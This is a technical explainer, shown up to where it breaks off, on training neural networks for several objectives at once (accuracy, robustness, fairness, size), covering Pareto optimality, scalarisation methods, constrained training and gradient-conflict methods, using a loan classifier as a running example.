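# Training neural networks for several objectives at once, and checking whether each is met

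## Several objectives, one network

Multi-objective training adjusts one neural network to do well on several qualities at once, such as accuracy, resistance to attack, equal treatment of groups of people and low running cost. The mathematics comes from operations research, where planners have long used it to weigh cost against safety or speed. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) surveys the spread of these methods into neural networks.

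A neural network is a function that turns an input (such as the details of a loan application) into an output (such as a probability of repayment) through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A small network has a few thousand weights, a large language model has billions, and training means finding good values for them. The developer first chooses a loss, a formula that measures how bad the network's outputs are on example data. Calculus then gives the gradient of the loss, the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction, computes the gradient again, and repeats this many thousands of times. Training changes the weights only to reduce the loss, so a quality that the developer cares about but leaves out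 of the formula will improve only by chance, if at all.

### A loan classifier

Suppose a bank wants a network to decide on loan applications. The network should be accurate, approving people who will repay and refusing people who will not. It should be robust, so that nobody can turn a refusal into an approval by slightly changing a figure or two on the form. It should be fair, which here means approving two groups of people at equal rates, and small enough to run cheaply. These four qualities are the objectives. Gradient descent needs a differentiable formula to represent each objective, called a training loss. After training, someone has to measure how well the network meets each objective, using a test metric.

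| Objective | A possible training loss | A possible test metric |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the network gives the true outcome a lower probability | Share of new applicants classified correctly |
| Robust | The same penalty on applications altered to raise it as far as possible | Robust accuracy: the share still classified correctly under the worst allowed small change |
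| Fair | Squared difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities | Demographic parity gap: the difference between the two groups' approval rates |
| Small | Sum of the absolute sizes of the weights, which pushes many of them to zero | Memory used and time per decision |

The network can't usefully be trained on the right-hand column directly, because approval is a yes-or-no decision. The network outputs a probability, and the bank approves anyone above one half. A tiny change in the weights shifts the probabilities slightly but flips almost no decisions, so the approval rates usually stay the same and occasionally jump. Their gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for adjusting the weights.

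The smooth substitute can miss a large disparity. In an invented example, everyone in one group has a predicted probability of 0.55, while in the other group half the people have 0.95 and half have 0.15. Both groups average 0.55, so the fairness loss is zero, but the bank approves everyone in the first group and only half of the second.

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, met the same problem when training models on census and law-school records. They required a minimum ratio between two groups' selection rates, as the four-fifths rule in US employment law does. When they replaced the yes-or-no step with an ordinary S-shaped curve, the ratio in the models' actual decisions fell well short of the minimum. Making the curve fifty times steeper, and so closer to a step, brought the ratio into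 line with the minimum. The fault can be fixed, but only someone who measures the ratio in the actual decisions will notice it.

A metric can also fail to measure the objective. In *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the records of 150,000 borrowers, 6.7% of whom fell seriously behind on a debt within two years. A standard support vector machine, a simpler classifier than a neural network, caught none of them. A model that flags nobody is right about 93.3% of these borrowers but is useless to a lender. Song and colleagues then made a missed default count four times as much as a false alarm. The classifier then caught some of the defaulters, though it still missed 64%.

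### Dominance and the Pareto front

Two models can't always be ranked when there are several losses, because one model may be better on one loss and worse on another. Given losses L₁, …, Lₘ, model *a* dominates model *b* if Lᵢ(*a*) ≤ Lᵢ(*b*) for every loss and Lᵢ(*a*) < Lᵢ(*b*) for at least one. A model is Pareto optimal (after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto) if no other achievable model dominates it. The Pareto front is the set of loss values that the Pareto-optimal models reach, usually a curve for two losses and a surface for three.

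Here are four versions of the loan classifier, with invented numbers:

| Model | Accuracy loss | Fairness loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.020 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.012 |

B is lower than D on both losses, so B dominates D and the bank has no reason to use D. Between any two of A, B and C, whichever is better on one loss is worse on the other. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (Hu, Ho and Yu, 2026) calls such models "not comparable". The bank, not an optimiser, has to decide how much accuracy a given amount of fairness is worth to it. A, B and C may not be Pareto optimal, because the definition covers every model that some setting of the weights could achieve, and a fifth model might dominate all three.

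The real network most similar to the loan classifier is a small one that Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, trained on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained one version for accuracy alone, another on attacked inputs, and a third on attacked inputs with a budget, which is an upper limit on the fairness loss. An attacked input is a record in which an algorithm has slightly shifted six numerical fields, such as age and weekly hours, in the direction that raises the loss. The table gives averages over three runs. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else, and the parity gap is the difference between men and women in how often the network predicts a high income.

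| Trained for | Balanced accuracy, normal inputs | Balanced accuracy, attacked inputs | Parity gap, normal inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 points |
| Accuracy under attack | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 points |
| Accuracy under attack, with a fairness budget | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 points |

Each version is best in one column, so none dominates another. But dominance depends on the choice of objectives. Without the column for normal inputs, the version trained under attack dominates the accuracy-only one, although its lead on the parity gap, a third of a point, is smaller than the variation between runs.

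The budget in this experiment limited the loss and controlled the metric only loosely. The tightest budget Rivas and Frank tried allowed a difference of about 7 points between the groups' average probabilities. Under attack, the network trained with it had a parity gap of 2.9 points. A logistic regression, in effect a network with no hidden layer, had a gap of 0.25 points under the same budget. Both gaps were smaller than the limit, but the formula did not guarantee this.

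### What training can actually reach

No practical procedure compares a network with every other achievable one. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) notes that finding Pareto-optimal solutions is NP-hard in general when the losses are not convex, which puts it among the problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Training settles for a weaker condition that depends only on the gradients at the current weights. A model is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of its losses' gradients is zero:

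r₁∇L₁ + … + rₘ∇Lₘ = 0, where every rᵢ ≥ 0 and r₁ + … + rₘ = 1.

At such a point, no direction lowers every loss at once, to first order. Such a direction would have a negative inner product with each gradient, and therefore with every weighted average of the gradients. But one of these averages is zero, so its inner product with any direction is zero.

Every Pareto-optimal model is Pareto stationary. The reverse needs extra conditions, and Chen and colleagues give two: every loss is convex, and every gradient has a positive weight in the average. A convex loss is flat only at its minimum, but the loss of a neural network can have many local minima. Descent can therefore stop at a model where every small step makes at least one loss worse, even though a more distant model is better on all of them. This is why Celik, Raimundo and Valera (2026), in *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass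 Backpropagation*, define optimality only locally, by comparison with nearby models.

The condition about positive shares also matters. A loan classifier could give every applicant a 10% probability of repaying, in a population where most people repay. Both groups would have the same average prediction, so the squared difference between them would be zero, its lowest possible value, and its gradient would also be zero. If fairness gets all the weight, the weighted average of the gradients is zero and the model is Pareto stationary. But a classifier that gives everyone the true average repayment rate is just as fair and has a lower accuracy loss, so it dominates the first one.

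### Objectives and tasks

The same formulas describe a network with several tasks, and the literature often treats multiple tasks and multiple objectives together. A task is something to predict. A bank that wants one network to predict both default and early repayment has two tasks, each with its own right answers. If it only wants to predict default, but wants the predictions to be both accurate and fair, it has one task and two objectives. Peitz and Hotegni (2024), in *Multi-objective Deep Learning*, similarly distinguish multiple primary tasks from secondary goals such as sparsity, fairness and interpretability.

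Tasks need not compete. A large enough network can in principle predict both default and early repayment accurately, in which case the Pareto front shrinks to a single point. Peitz and Hotegni suspect that this is why a network trained to identify several handwritten digits showed no apparent conflict between its tasks. Learning one task can even help with another. Celik and colleagues therefore call the conflicts in multi-task learning weak, and those between accuracy and fairness, or between helpfulness and harmlessness in a language model, strong. A method that removes all visible conflict between two tasks may thus do much less for the loan classifier.

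### Inherent and avoidable trade-offs

An inherent trade-off is a conflict that remains even with unlimited data, network size and computing power. Suppose 80% of one group would repay a loan and 60% of the other. A classifier that makes no errors approves exactly those people, so its demographic parity gap is 20 percentage points. To close the gap, the bank must refuse people who would repay or approve people who would not. If the groups are equally large, at least 10% of decisions must be wrong.

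Than (2026) proves a related result in *No-Free-Fairness* for outcomes that are partly chance, where fairness means equal error rates across groups. If even the best possible rule errs on 15% of one group, any rule with equal error rates errs on at least 15% of people overall, however easy the other group is to predict.

A trade-off is avoidable when it is caused by limited data, a small network or the training method. For example, a group that makes up 2% of the records gives the network little to learn from, so its members may get worse predictions even where a perfect rule exists. More records can then improve both accuracy and fairness. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026) cites research in which this happened, and other research that improved both by accounting for bias in the existing data. Than also gives a worst-case theorem about finite data, in which the expected ratio between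 the groups' error rates is at least one quarter. A ratio of one means equal treatment, so this bound alone does not rule out a fair outcome.

If repayment depends on income in one group and on savings in the other, a network too small to learn both patterns will fit the larger group, and no amount of data will improve its predictions for the smaller one. The bank's fourth objective, a small network, therefore conflicts directly with its third.

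Song and colleagues added a fairness term to their loss and raised its weight step by step. At a weight of 0.9, the gap between borrowers under 25 and older ones in the share of defaulters caught had fallen from 12.7 percentage points to 0.15, and the average cost of errors had not risen. The 0.15 figure is somewhat suspect, because the proportions they report imply only about 217 defaulters under 25, so one person more or less moves that group's rate by almost half a point. At a weight of 2, the gap was 48.9 points and the average cost of errors was also higher, so raising the weight further had produced a dominated model. Khatti and colleagues found that, on their data, a hard limit on unfairness reduced accuracy less than a penalty added to the loss.

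A single curve does not show whether a trade-off is inherent. When Rivas and Frank tightened their budget from the loosest setting to the tightest, the network's parity gap under attack fell from 14.8 points to 2.9, and its balanced accuracy fell from 73.1% to 67.0%. Some of the lost accuracy is probably inherent, because more men than women in that census data earn above $50,000. To find out how much, someone would have to repeat the experiment with more data, a larger network and other training methods. Rivas and Frank name two comparisons that still need to be run, one with the fairness limit but no attacks and one with a fixed fairness weight in place of the budget.

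### Interpretability

Interpretability is the attempt to describe a system's internals in a way that people can understand, following the definition in *Explaining Explanations* (2018). *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) argues that the term has no formal technical meaning, and traces the demand for it to cases where test-set performance diverges from real-world consequences. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) says interpretability is needed when a problem isn't fully specified, such as when the loss is a proxy for the real goal or when two objectives trade off in ways not fully known. By the same account, sorting mail by postal code doesn't need it. The question here is whether someone can tell, by examining a network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output), if an objective has been met when the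 test metrics leave that open. A network could have a parity gap of zero on last year's loan applicants, yet infer each applicant's sex from occupation and marital status and treat next year's applicants quite differently.

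## Turning several objectives into one training loss

Gradient descent lowers one number, so a developer with several training losses has to combine them into a single formula, a step called scalarisation. The formula limits which Pareto-optimal models training can reach. It also determines whether the developer has to choose weights, a limit or an order of priority beforehand.

### The weighted sum

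The simplest formula multiplies each loss by a weight and adds the results:

w₁L₁ + … + wₘLₘ, where every wᵢ ≥ 0.

The gradient of a weighted sum of losses is the same weighted sum of their separate gradients, so this loss fits into ordinary training code. Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026), in *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, use it to train a network that rewrites people's records before a second network makes a decision about them, such as whether to approve a loan. Their loss combines the prediction error, the gap between groups, and a privacy term that is low when a third network can't tell a person's group from the rewritten record. They choose the three weights, which add up to one, by searching over results on held-out data.

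If every weight is positive, a model that minimises the weighted sum is Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would have a lower sum. The reverse is false. Suppose only three models are achievable:

| Model | L₁ | L₂ | Weighted sum, weights w and 1 − w | Worst case, weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 1 − w | 0.5 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | w | 0.5 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

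R is Pareto optimal, because P is worse than R on L₂ and Q is worse than R on L₁. But minimizing the weighted sum never selects R. R's weighted sum is always 0.6, while either P or Q has a sum of at most 0.5, because either w or 1 − w is at most 0.5. A developer who wanted a compromise would get only P or Q, however many weights they tried.

On a plot of L₁ against L₂, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Minimising the sum moves this line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching an achievable model. That model is never R, because R is farther from the origin than the line joining P and Q, so P or Q always has a smaller sum. As Chen and colleagues explain, a weighted sum finds only the convex part of the Pareto front, and if the whole front bulges away from the origin, it finds only the endpoints.

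*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example with a continuous range of models. Let L₁ = cos x and L₂ = sin x, with x between 0 and π/2, so that the Pareto front is a quarter of a circle. For any positive weight c, the weighted sum cos x + c sin x is concave, so its minimum is at an endpoint, which is π/2 if c is below 1 and 0 if c is above 1. Every x in between is also Pareto optimal, but no value of c makes it the minimum.

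If both losses are averages over applicants, the bank could get around this by tossing a coin for each applicant to choose between P and Q. Both expected losses would be 0.5, lower than R's. But two identical applicants could then get different answers, which the bank would find hard to defend.

If all the losses are convex, varying the weights on them recovers the whole range of optimal trade-offs. Neural network losses are not convex, so some optimal trade-offs may be unreachable this way. Ramirez and colleagues point out that checking whether this happens near the desired compromise requires solving the harder problem first.

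The effect of the weights also depends on the units of the losses. The loan models A, B and C from the previous section have accuracy losses of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.45 and fairness losses of 0.020, 0.010 and 0.004. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and fairness a weight of v, the weighted sum is lowest for A when v is below 5, for B when v is between 5 and about 17, and for C above that. With equal weights, the sum is therefore lowest for A. But if the bank writes the difference between the groups in percentage points instead of fractions, the squared difference becomes 10,000 times larger, and the sum with equal weights is lowest for C, even though the models haven't changed.

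The example also shows that evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced compromises, since every v from 0 to 5 gives the same model. *SURF* (2026) treats this as a sampling bias and adjusts the weights from run to run to spread the models evenly along the front.

Some methods remove the units automatically. Impartial Multi-Task Learning, a method in Chen and colleagues' survey, replaces each loss L with eˢL − s and trains the number s along with the network. For a given L, the best s makes eˢL equal to 1, so every loss contributes the same amount whatever its units. Substituting that s back in gives 1 + log L, so halving the fairness loss counts for as much as halving the accuracy loss. This solves the problem of units, but it also fixes the trade-off between accuracy and fairness, which the bank should have decided. The method works badly for a loss that can reach zero, such as a squared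 difference between groups, because the logarithm falls without limit as the loss approaches zero, and training can keep lowering the total through tiny improvements in that loss.

### The weighted worst case

Tchebycheff scalarisation, which takes its name from the mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, minimises the largest weighted shortfall instead of the sum:

max over i of wᵢ(Lᵢ − zᵢ).

Here zᵢ is an ideal value, set at or slightly below the lowest Lᵢ could reach if it were the only objective. In the three-model example, with ideal values of zero and equal weights, the worst case is 0.3 for R and 0.5 for P and Q, so this formula selects R, the compromise.

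Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, state the general theorem that a model is weakly Pareto optimal if and only if it minimises the largest weighted shortfall for some set of weights. Weakly Pareto optimal means that no other achievable model is strictly better on every loss. The proof is short if each zᵢ is strictly below every achievable value of Lᵢ. If a model minimises the largest weighted shortfall, no other model can be better on every loss, because its largest weighted shortfall would then be smaller still. For the converse, we can make each weight proportional to 1/(Lᵢ − zᵢ), where the Lᵢ are the losses of a weakly Pareto-optimal model. That model's weighted shortfalls are then all equal, so a model with a smaller largest shortfall would have to be better on every loss, which weak Pareto optimality rules out.

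A minimiser of the worst case may be only weakly Pareto optimal. For example, a fourth model with losses of 0.6 and 0.5 would dominate R, but both would have a worst case of 0.3, so training might return either. A unique minimiser is Pareto optimal in the full sense.

The proof also shows that the weighted shortfalls are usually equal at the minimum, so a loss with three times another's weight ends up with a third of its shortfall. The choice of model still depends on the units of the losses. With ideal values of zero and equal weights, minimizing the worst case selects loan model A only because accuracy losses are the larger numbers. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026), which trains agents on several rewards, rescales each reward by the lowest and highest values seen so far in training. Rescaling the losses in the same way across A, B and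 C puts A at (0, 1), B at about (0.33, 0.38) and C at (1, 0), and equal weights then select B.

The maximum of the weighted shortfalls is hard to minimise by gradient descent because the solution is usually at a point where two of them tie, and the maximum has no gradient there. Near a tie, each step lowers whichever loss is currently worse and may raise the other, so training zigzags. For convex losses, the number of steps needed to get within an error ε grows like 1/ε², compared with 1/ε for a smooth function. With ε = 0.01, that means roughly 10,000 steps instead of 100.

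Lin and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

μ log( exp(w₁(L₁ − z₁)/μ) + … + exp(wₘ(Lₘ − zₘ)/μ) ).

This is never below the true worst case and exceeds it by at most μ log m. Its gradient mixes the gradients of all the losses, with a larger share for losses that are further behind. When μ is close to zero, nearly all of the gradient comes from the worst loss. When μ is large, the shares even out and the formula approaches a weighted sum, which can miss some Pareto-optimal models whatever the weights. In the three-model example with equal weights, R has the lowest value at μ = 0.1 (0.37, against 0.50 for P and Q) but not at μ = 1 (0.99, against 0.97). The ranking changes near μ = 0.6. Lin and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every Pareto-optimal model is reachable with some weights once μ is small enough. They found no single μ that was best on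 all five engineering problems they tried.

*GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with several rewards, compared scalarisation methods and found the smooth version of the maximum the most robust on strongly non-convex fronts, though it had to estimate the ideal values during training. Lin and colleagues trained one network on indoor photographs to label objects and estimate depth and the direction each surface faces. Compared with a separate network for each task, the smooth version was 8.5% better on average, an equally weighted sum was 0.9% better, and the plain maximum was 5.7% worse. The smooth version did not improve every task. Its depth error was 26% lower than the separate network's, but its mean error on surface direction was 26.6 degrees against 25.0. Because these are three separate tasks, the gains may not carry over to accuracy and fairness.

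### A budget on one loss

A developer can instead minimise one loss while another stays under a limit:

minimise L₁ subject to L₂ ≤ b.

In the three-model example, a budget of b = 0.6 rules out P, and R has a lower L₁ than Q. Changing b lets the developer reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off, including those a weighted sum misses.

Gradient descent can't obey an inequality directly, so the limit has to become part of the formula. Consider the term λ(L₂ − b), where λ can be any number from zero upwards and takes whatever value makes the term largest. If L₂ is within the budget, the largest possible value is zero. If L₂ is over the budget, the term can grow without limit. So the problem

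min over the network's weights, max over λ ≥ 0, of L₁ + λ(L₂ − b)

has the same solutions as the original one, because a model over budget has an infinite loss and a model within budget has just L₁. The expression L₁ + λ(L₂ − b) is the Lagrangian, and λ is its multiplier. Training alternates between two updates:

1. λ ← max(0, λ + η(L₂ − b)), where η is a step size.
2. The network takes a descent step along ∇L₁ + λ∇L₂.

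The network's update is a weighted-sum step with λ as the weight, and a fixed weight is the special case η = 0. Suppose the fairness budget is 0.010 and η is 10. While the fairness loss is 0.030, λ rises by 0.2 per step, which puts more weight on fairness until the loss comes down. If the loss falls to 0.006, λ drops by 0.04 per step, and the weight shifts back toward accuracy. If λ settles above zero, L₂ equals the budget, and λ is the rate at which L₁ would fall if the developer relaxed the budget slightly. If λ never stops growing, it often means that no model the network can reach meets the budget.

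The multiplier adds up past violations, so it reacts late. When L₂ comes down to b, λ is at its highest, so training pushes L₂ below b before λ can fall again. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes this oscillation and a more serious fault, that some solutions are not minima of the Lagrangian. In the cosine example, cos x + λ sin x curves downwards for every λ. The right compromise is a peak of this function, so gradient descent moves away from it.

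The augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty. When the loss is over budget, the formula becomes

L₁ + λ(L₂ − b) + (c/2)(L₂ − b)².

The effective weight on ∇L₂ is now λ + c(L₂ − b), or zero if that is negative, so it changes immediately with the excess L₂ − b. The penalty also changes the curvature. In the cosine example with a budget of sin x ≤ 0.5, the plain Lagrangian has a second derivative of about −1.15 at the solution, and the penalty adds 0.75c. Any c above about 1.54 therefore changes the solution from a local maximum to a local minimum.

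With the squared penalty alone and no λ term, training settles where c times the excess equals the multiplier that the solution needs, so the constrained loss always ends slightly over budget. Reducing the excess to zero requires an ever larger c, which makes the training loss so steep in some directions that gradient descent can only take tiny steps. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that adding the multiplier λ eases this problem because c no longer has to be extremely large.

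Many developers use a different fix, called PI control, which adds to each multiplier update a term proportional to the change in the excess since the last step. When the excess is shrinking, this term is negative and slows the multiplier down before it overshoots. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien proved that, if the network takes one ordinary gradient step per multiplier update, PI control is exactly equivalent to the augmented Lagrangian for equality constraints and converges to the same solutions for budgets. With PI control, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct x in the cosine example at every budget they tried.

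### A weight or a budget?

A weight sets how much one loss counts relative to another, such as counting one unit of fairness loss as much as five units of accuracy loss. The developer then has to train the model to find out what level of fairness that weight produces. A budget lets the developer set the fairness level in advance, but how much accuracy the model loses to meet it is still unknown until after training.

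Ramirez and colleagues measured how much trial and error it can take to choose a loss weight. They wanted a network that reads handwritten digits to keep at most half of its connections. Finding a suitable weight took seven training runs, which kept 84.5%, 25.3%, 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and finally 50.5%. The last result is slightly over the limit but within their one-point tolerance. They say that overshooting the target hurts performance, but training accuracy was only 0.02 points lower with a quarter of the connections (99.97%) than with half (99.99%). An earlier study had met the same kind of limit in a single run by using a budget.

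In a second experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 400 points and required the average predicted probability of one class to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the weights produced an average of 70%, but 15 of the step sizes did. The closest weight gave an average of 75% and an accuracy of 74%, compared with 84% accuracy with the budget. The comparison somewhat favours the budget, because a weight and a step size are different quantities and need not be tested at the same 20 values. The multiplier settled at 1.83, between the neighbouring tested weights of 1 and 2.15, and the researchers accept that a finer search might have found a weight that works. The better argument for the budget is that its multiplier reached 1.83 without a search. The budget added about 5% to the computing time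 in this experiment and under 2% for the digit network.

They also argue that a limit makes people more accountable, because raising a fairness limit from 0.01 to 0.02 visibly relaxes a requirement, while lowering a weight does the same thing but looks like routine tuning. This applies only if there is a real requirement. If the bank merely prefers more equal approval rates and has no particular level in mind, it would have to invent one to set a limit. A model that meets the limit on the training data may still exceed it on new applicants, whether it was trained with a limit or a fixed weight.

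Budgets reduce the problem of units but don't remove it. If the bank multiplies both its fairness loss and the budget by 10,000, the set of acceptable models stays the same. But the multiplier now rises 10,000 times faster, and each unit of it has 10,000 times the effect on the network, so the bank has to divide η by 100 million to get the same training run.

A developer can also combine the methods. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts hard limits on safety and applies the smooth worst case to the remaining objectives. The developer can still reach every optimal trade-off among the safe policies by changing the weights.

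### Strict priority

Tightening the budget on one loss as far as possible gives that loss strict priority. *Balancing Multi-modal Sensor Learning via Multi-objective Optimization* (2025) writes this as minimising L₂ among the models that minimise L₁, which is the same as setting the budget on L₁ to its lowest possible value. If the bank put accuracy first, it would choose loan model A, even if B were perfectly fair and had an accuracy loss of 0.301 instead of 0.35. Strict priority therefore makes most sense when many models are practically tied on the more important loss, which can happen when a network is large enough to fit its training data in many ways.

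Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, apply a looser version to a language model that solves mathematics problems, where a correct answer matters more than a short one. With weights of 1 for correctness and 0.5 for brevity, a model that loses 10 points of correctness and gains 30 of brevity gets a better total. To prevent this, they first train specialist models, such as one for correct reasoning and one for short answers. They then check each of the main model's answers against the objectives in order of importance. The reasoning specialist corrects wrong answers. The brevity specialist corrects answers that are correct and well reasoned but longer than the average for that question. Answers that pass every check are left uncorrected. A further step removes any part of a correction that conflicts with a more important specialist, much like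 the gradient methods in the next section.

With two specialists, the main model kept all the gains in accuracy and reasoning and 46.9% of the gain in brevity. With four, it kept about 90% of the gains in accuracy and correct reasoning, while the best other method kept about 57%. Jang and colleagues call their method a local heuristic and do not claim that it is guaranteed to follow the order overall.

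### Smooth losses and yes-or-no decisions

As the previous section showed, a smooth fairness loss can be zero while approval rates differ, so even a strict budget on it doesn't limit the demographic parity gap. Suppose the budget is 0.001, and everyone in one group has a predicted probability of 0.51 while everyone in the other has 0.49. The squared difference is 0.0004, which is within the budget. But the bank approves everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, a gap of 100 percentage points.

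The mismatch can be worse when the loss uses unbounded raw scores instead of probabilities. Suppose the bank approves scores above zero. If nine people in one group score 1 and the tenth scores −9, while nine people in the other group score −1 and the tenth scores 9, both groups average zero, but their approval rates are 90% and 10%. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) calls the difference between the smooth measure and the real one the surrogate-fairness gap, and finds that it tends to be larger for unbounded scores. In *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) penalise differences in average raw scores. They warn that a lower penalty doesn't guarantee a smaller gap in decisions, so they measure that gap separately. On census records, the gap in decisions shrank by 41% and accuracy fell by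 about one point.

A budget can limit the gap in decisions if nearly all the smooth scores are close to 0 or 1. Suppose every score is within γ of the yes-or-no decision it leads to, and the groups' average scores differ by at most ε. Replacing the scores with decisions moves each group's average by at most γ, so the gap in decisions is at most ε + 2γ. Khatti and colleagues give this bound as ε + γ, which is too small. In the example with 0.51 and 0.49, ε is 0.02 and γ is 0.49, so their bound is 51 percentage points, but the actual gap is 100.

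The steep curve that brought Khatti and colleagues' measured ratios into line with their limits is meant to make γ small. A curve fifty times steeper than the standard one turns 0.51 into 0.62 and 0.49 into 0.38. The squared difference becomes 0.06, sixty times the bank's budget, so training has to reduce it. But such a curve is almost flat away from the threshold, so an applicant with a probability of 0.9 contributes almost nothing to the gradient of the fairness loss. Khatti and colleagues did not find that this made training harder, but they used a more elaborate optimiser than gradient descent, and the steepness may cause more trouble without it.

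## Conflicting gradients, and models that offer many trade-offs

The formula that combines the losses determines which compromise training aims for, but a single gradient descent step can lower the total while raising one of the losses. Two losses are in gradient conflict when their gradients have a negative inner product at the current weights. A small step down the gradient of one loss then raises the other.

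For example, a loan classifier with two weights might have an accuracy loss L₁ with gradient g₁ = (1, 0) and a fairness loss L₂ with gradient g₂ = (−2, 1). The inner product of the gradients is −2, so the losses conflict. If training moves the weights by −ηd, where η is a small step size, each loss falls by about η times the inner product of its gradient with d. An equally weighted sum of the losses uses d = g₁ + g₂ = (−1, 1), which lowers the fairness loss by about 3η and raises the accuracy loss by about η.

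### Steps that lower both losses

The multiple gradient descent algorithm, or MGDA, looks for a d that lowers every loss. Among all weighted averages of the gradients, it picks the shortest vector. With two losses, the average is

d = αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ = g₂ + α(g₁ − g₂), where 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The squared length of d is a quadratic function of α. Its derivative is zero when d has a zero inner product with g₁ − g₂, which gives

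α = g₂·(g₂ − g₁) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖².

If this value is below 0 or above 1, the nearer endpoint is the solution. In the example, α = 7/10 and d = (0.1, 0.3). Because d is perpendicular to g₁ − g₂, it has the same inner product with both gradients, so both losses fall by the same amount, here 0.1η. That inner product equals the squared length of d, so it is positive unless d is zero. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) notes that the model is Pareto stationary when d is zero.

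MGDA, like a weighted sum, is sensitive to the units of the losses, because changing the units changes the lengths of the gradients. If two gradients are perpendicular and have lengths 10 and 1, MGDA gives them weights of 1/101 and 100/101, so the loss with the shorter gradient dominates. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, note that in practice developers rescale the gradients first.

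PCGrad, short for projecting conflicting gradients, removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂ = (1, 0) + 0.4(−2, 1) = (0.2, 0.4)

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁ = (−2, 1) + 2(1, 0) = (0, 1)

The step uses the sum of the projected gradients, g₁′ + g₂′ = (0.2, 1.4). With two losses, this step can't raise either loss to first order, because g₂′ is perpendicular to g₁ and g₁′ is perpendicular to g₂. With three or more losses, PCGrad projects each gradient against the others in random order, and a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

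| Method | Direction d | Fall in accuracy loss | Fall in fairness loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | (−1, 1) | −1 × η | 3 × η |
| MGDA | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.1 × η | 0.1 × η |
| PCGrad | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.2 × η | 1 × η |

A third method, CAGrad, stays closer to the plain average of the gradients. It chooses the d with the best worst-case improvement, but d may differ from the average by at most c times the average's length. How well this protects a loss depends on c. In the example, the accuracy loss still rises unless c exceeds about 0.71.

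PCGrad's direction in the example can also be written as 3g₁ + 1.4g₂, a weighted sum with 68% of the weight on accuracy, compared with 70% for MGDA. Kurin and colleagues prove that PCGrad always follows a weighted sum of the gradients, with weights that change from step to step. A developer could therefore ask whether fixed weights would work just as well.

### The dispute over weighted sums

Kurin and colleagues compared these methods with the simplest alternative, adding the losses with equal weights. In one test, they trained a network on CelebA, a collection of 200,000 celebrity photographs, to predict 40 yes-or-no attributes of each face. They tuned the regularisation (techniques that reduce overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights) separately for each method. The table gives average accuracy on test photographs over three runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

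| Method | Test accuracy | Minutes per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 90.90% ± 0.08 | 4.8 |
| MGDA | 90.22% ± 0.10 | about 12 |
| PCGrad | 90.93% ± 0.11 | 169 |
| Random weights, redrawn at every step | 90.99% ± 0.08 | 5.1 |

PCGrad took 35 times as long as the plain sum because it computed 40 separate gradients over all the shared weights. Its lead of 0.03 points over the sum is well within the error. Random weights, which ignore conflict, had the highest average. In another test, with 50 simulated robot tasks, one run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA, and no method was significantly better.

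Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods act as regularisers. Without explicit regularisation, the plain sum and most of the other methods quickly drove the training loss on every CelebA task close to its minimum, so conflicting gradients were not preventing the network from fitting the tasks. MGDA can stop at any Pareto-stationary point, including many where the sum of the losses could still fall. Stopping early is a familiar way to reduce overfitting.

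This result assumes equal weights, good regularisation, and tasks that one network can fit at the same time. Kurin and colleagues describe a concurrent review by Xin and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion by tuning the weights instead.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, replied with a theorem about trade-offs that no choice of weights can reach. They studied a linear network with a shared layer of width q, trained on k prediction tasks with squared errors. If q is at least k, the network can fit every task as well as a separate linear model could, so the Pareto front is a single point that any positive weights reach. If q is smaller, the tasks compete for the shared layer.

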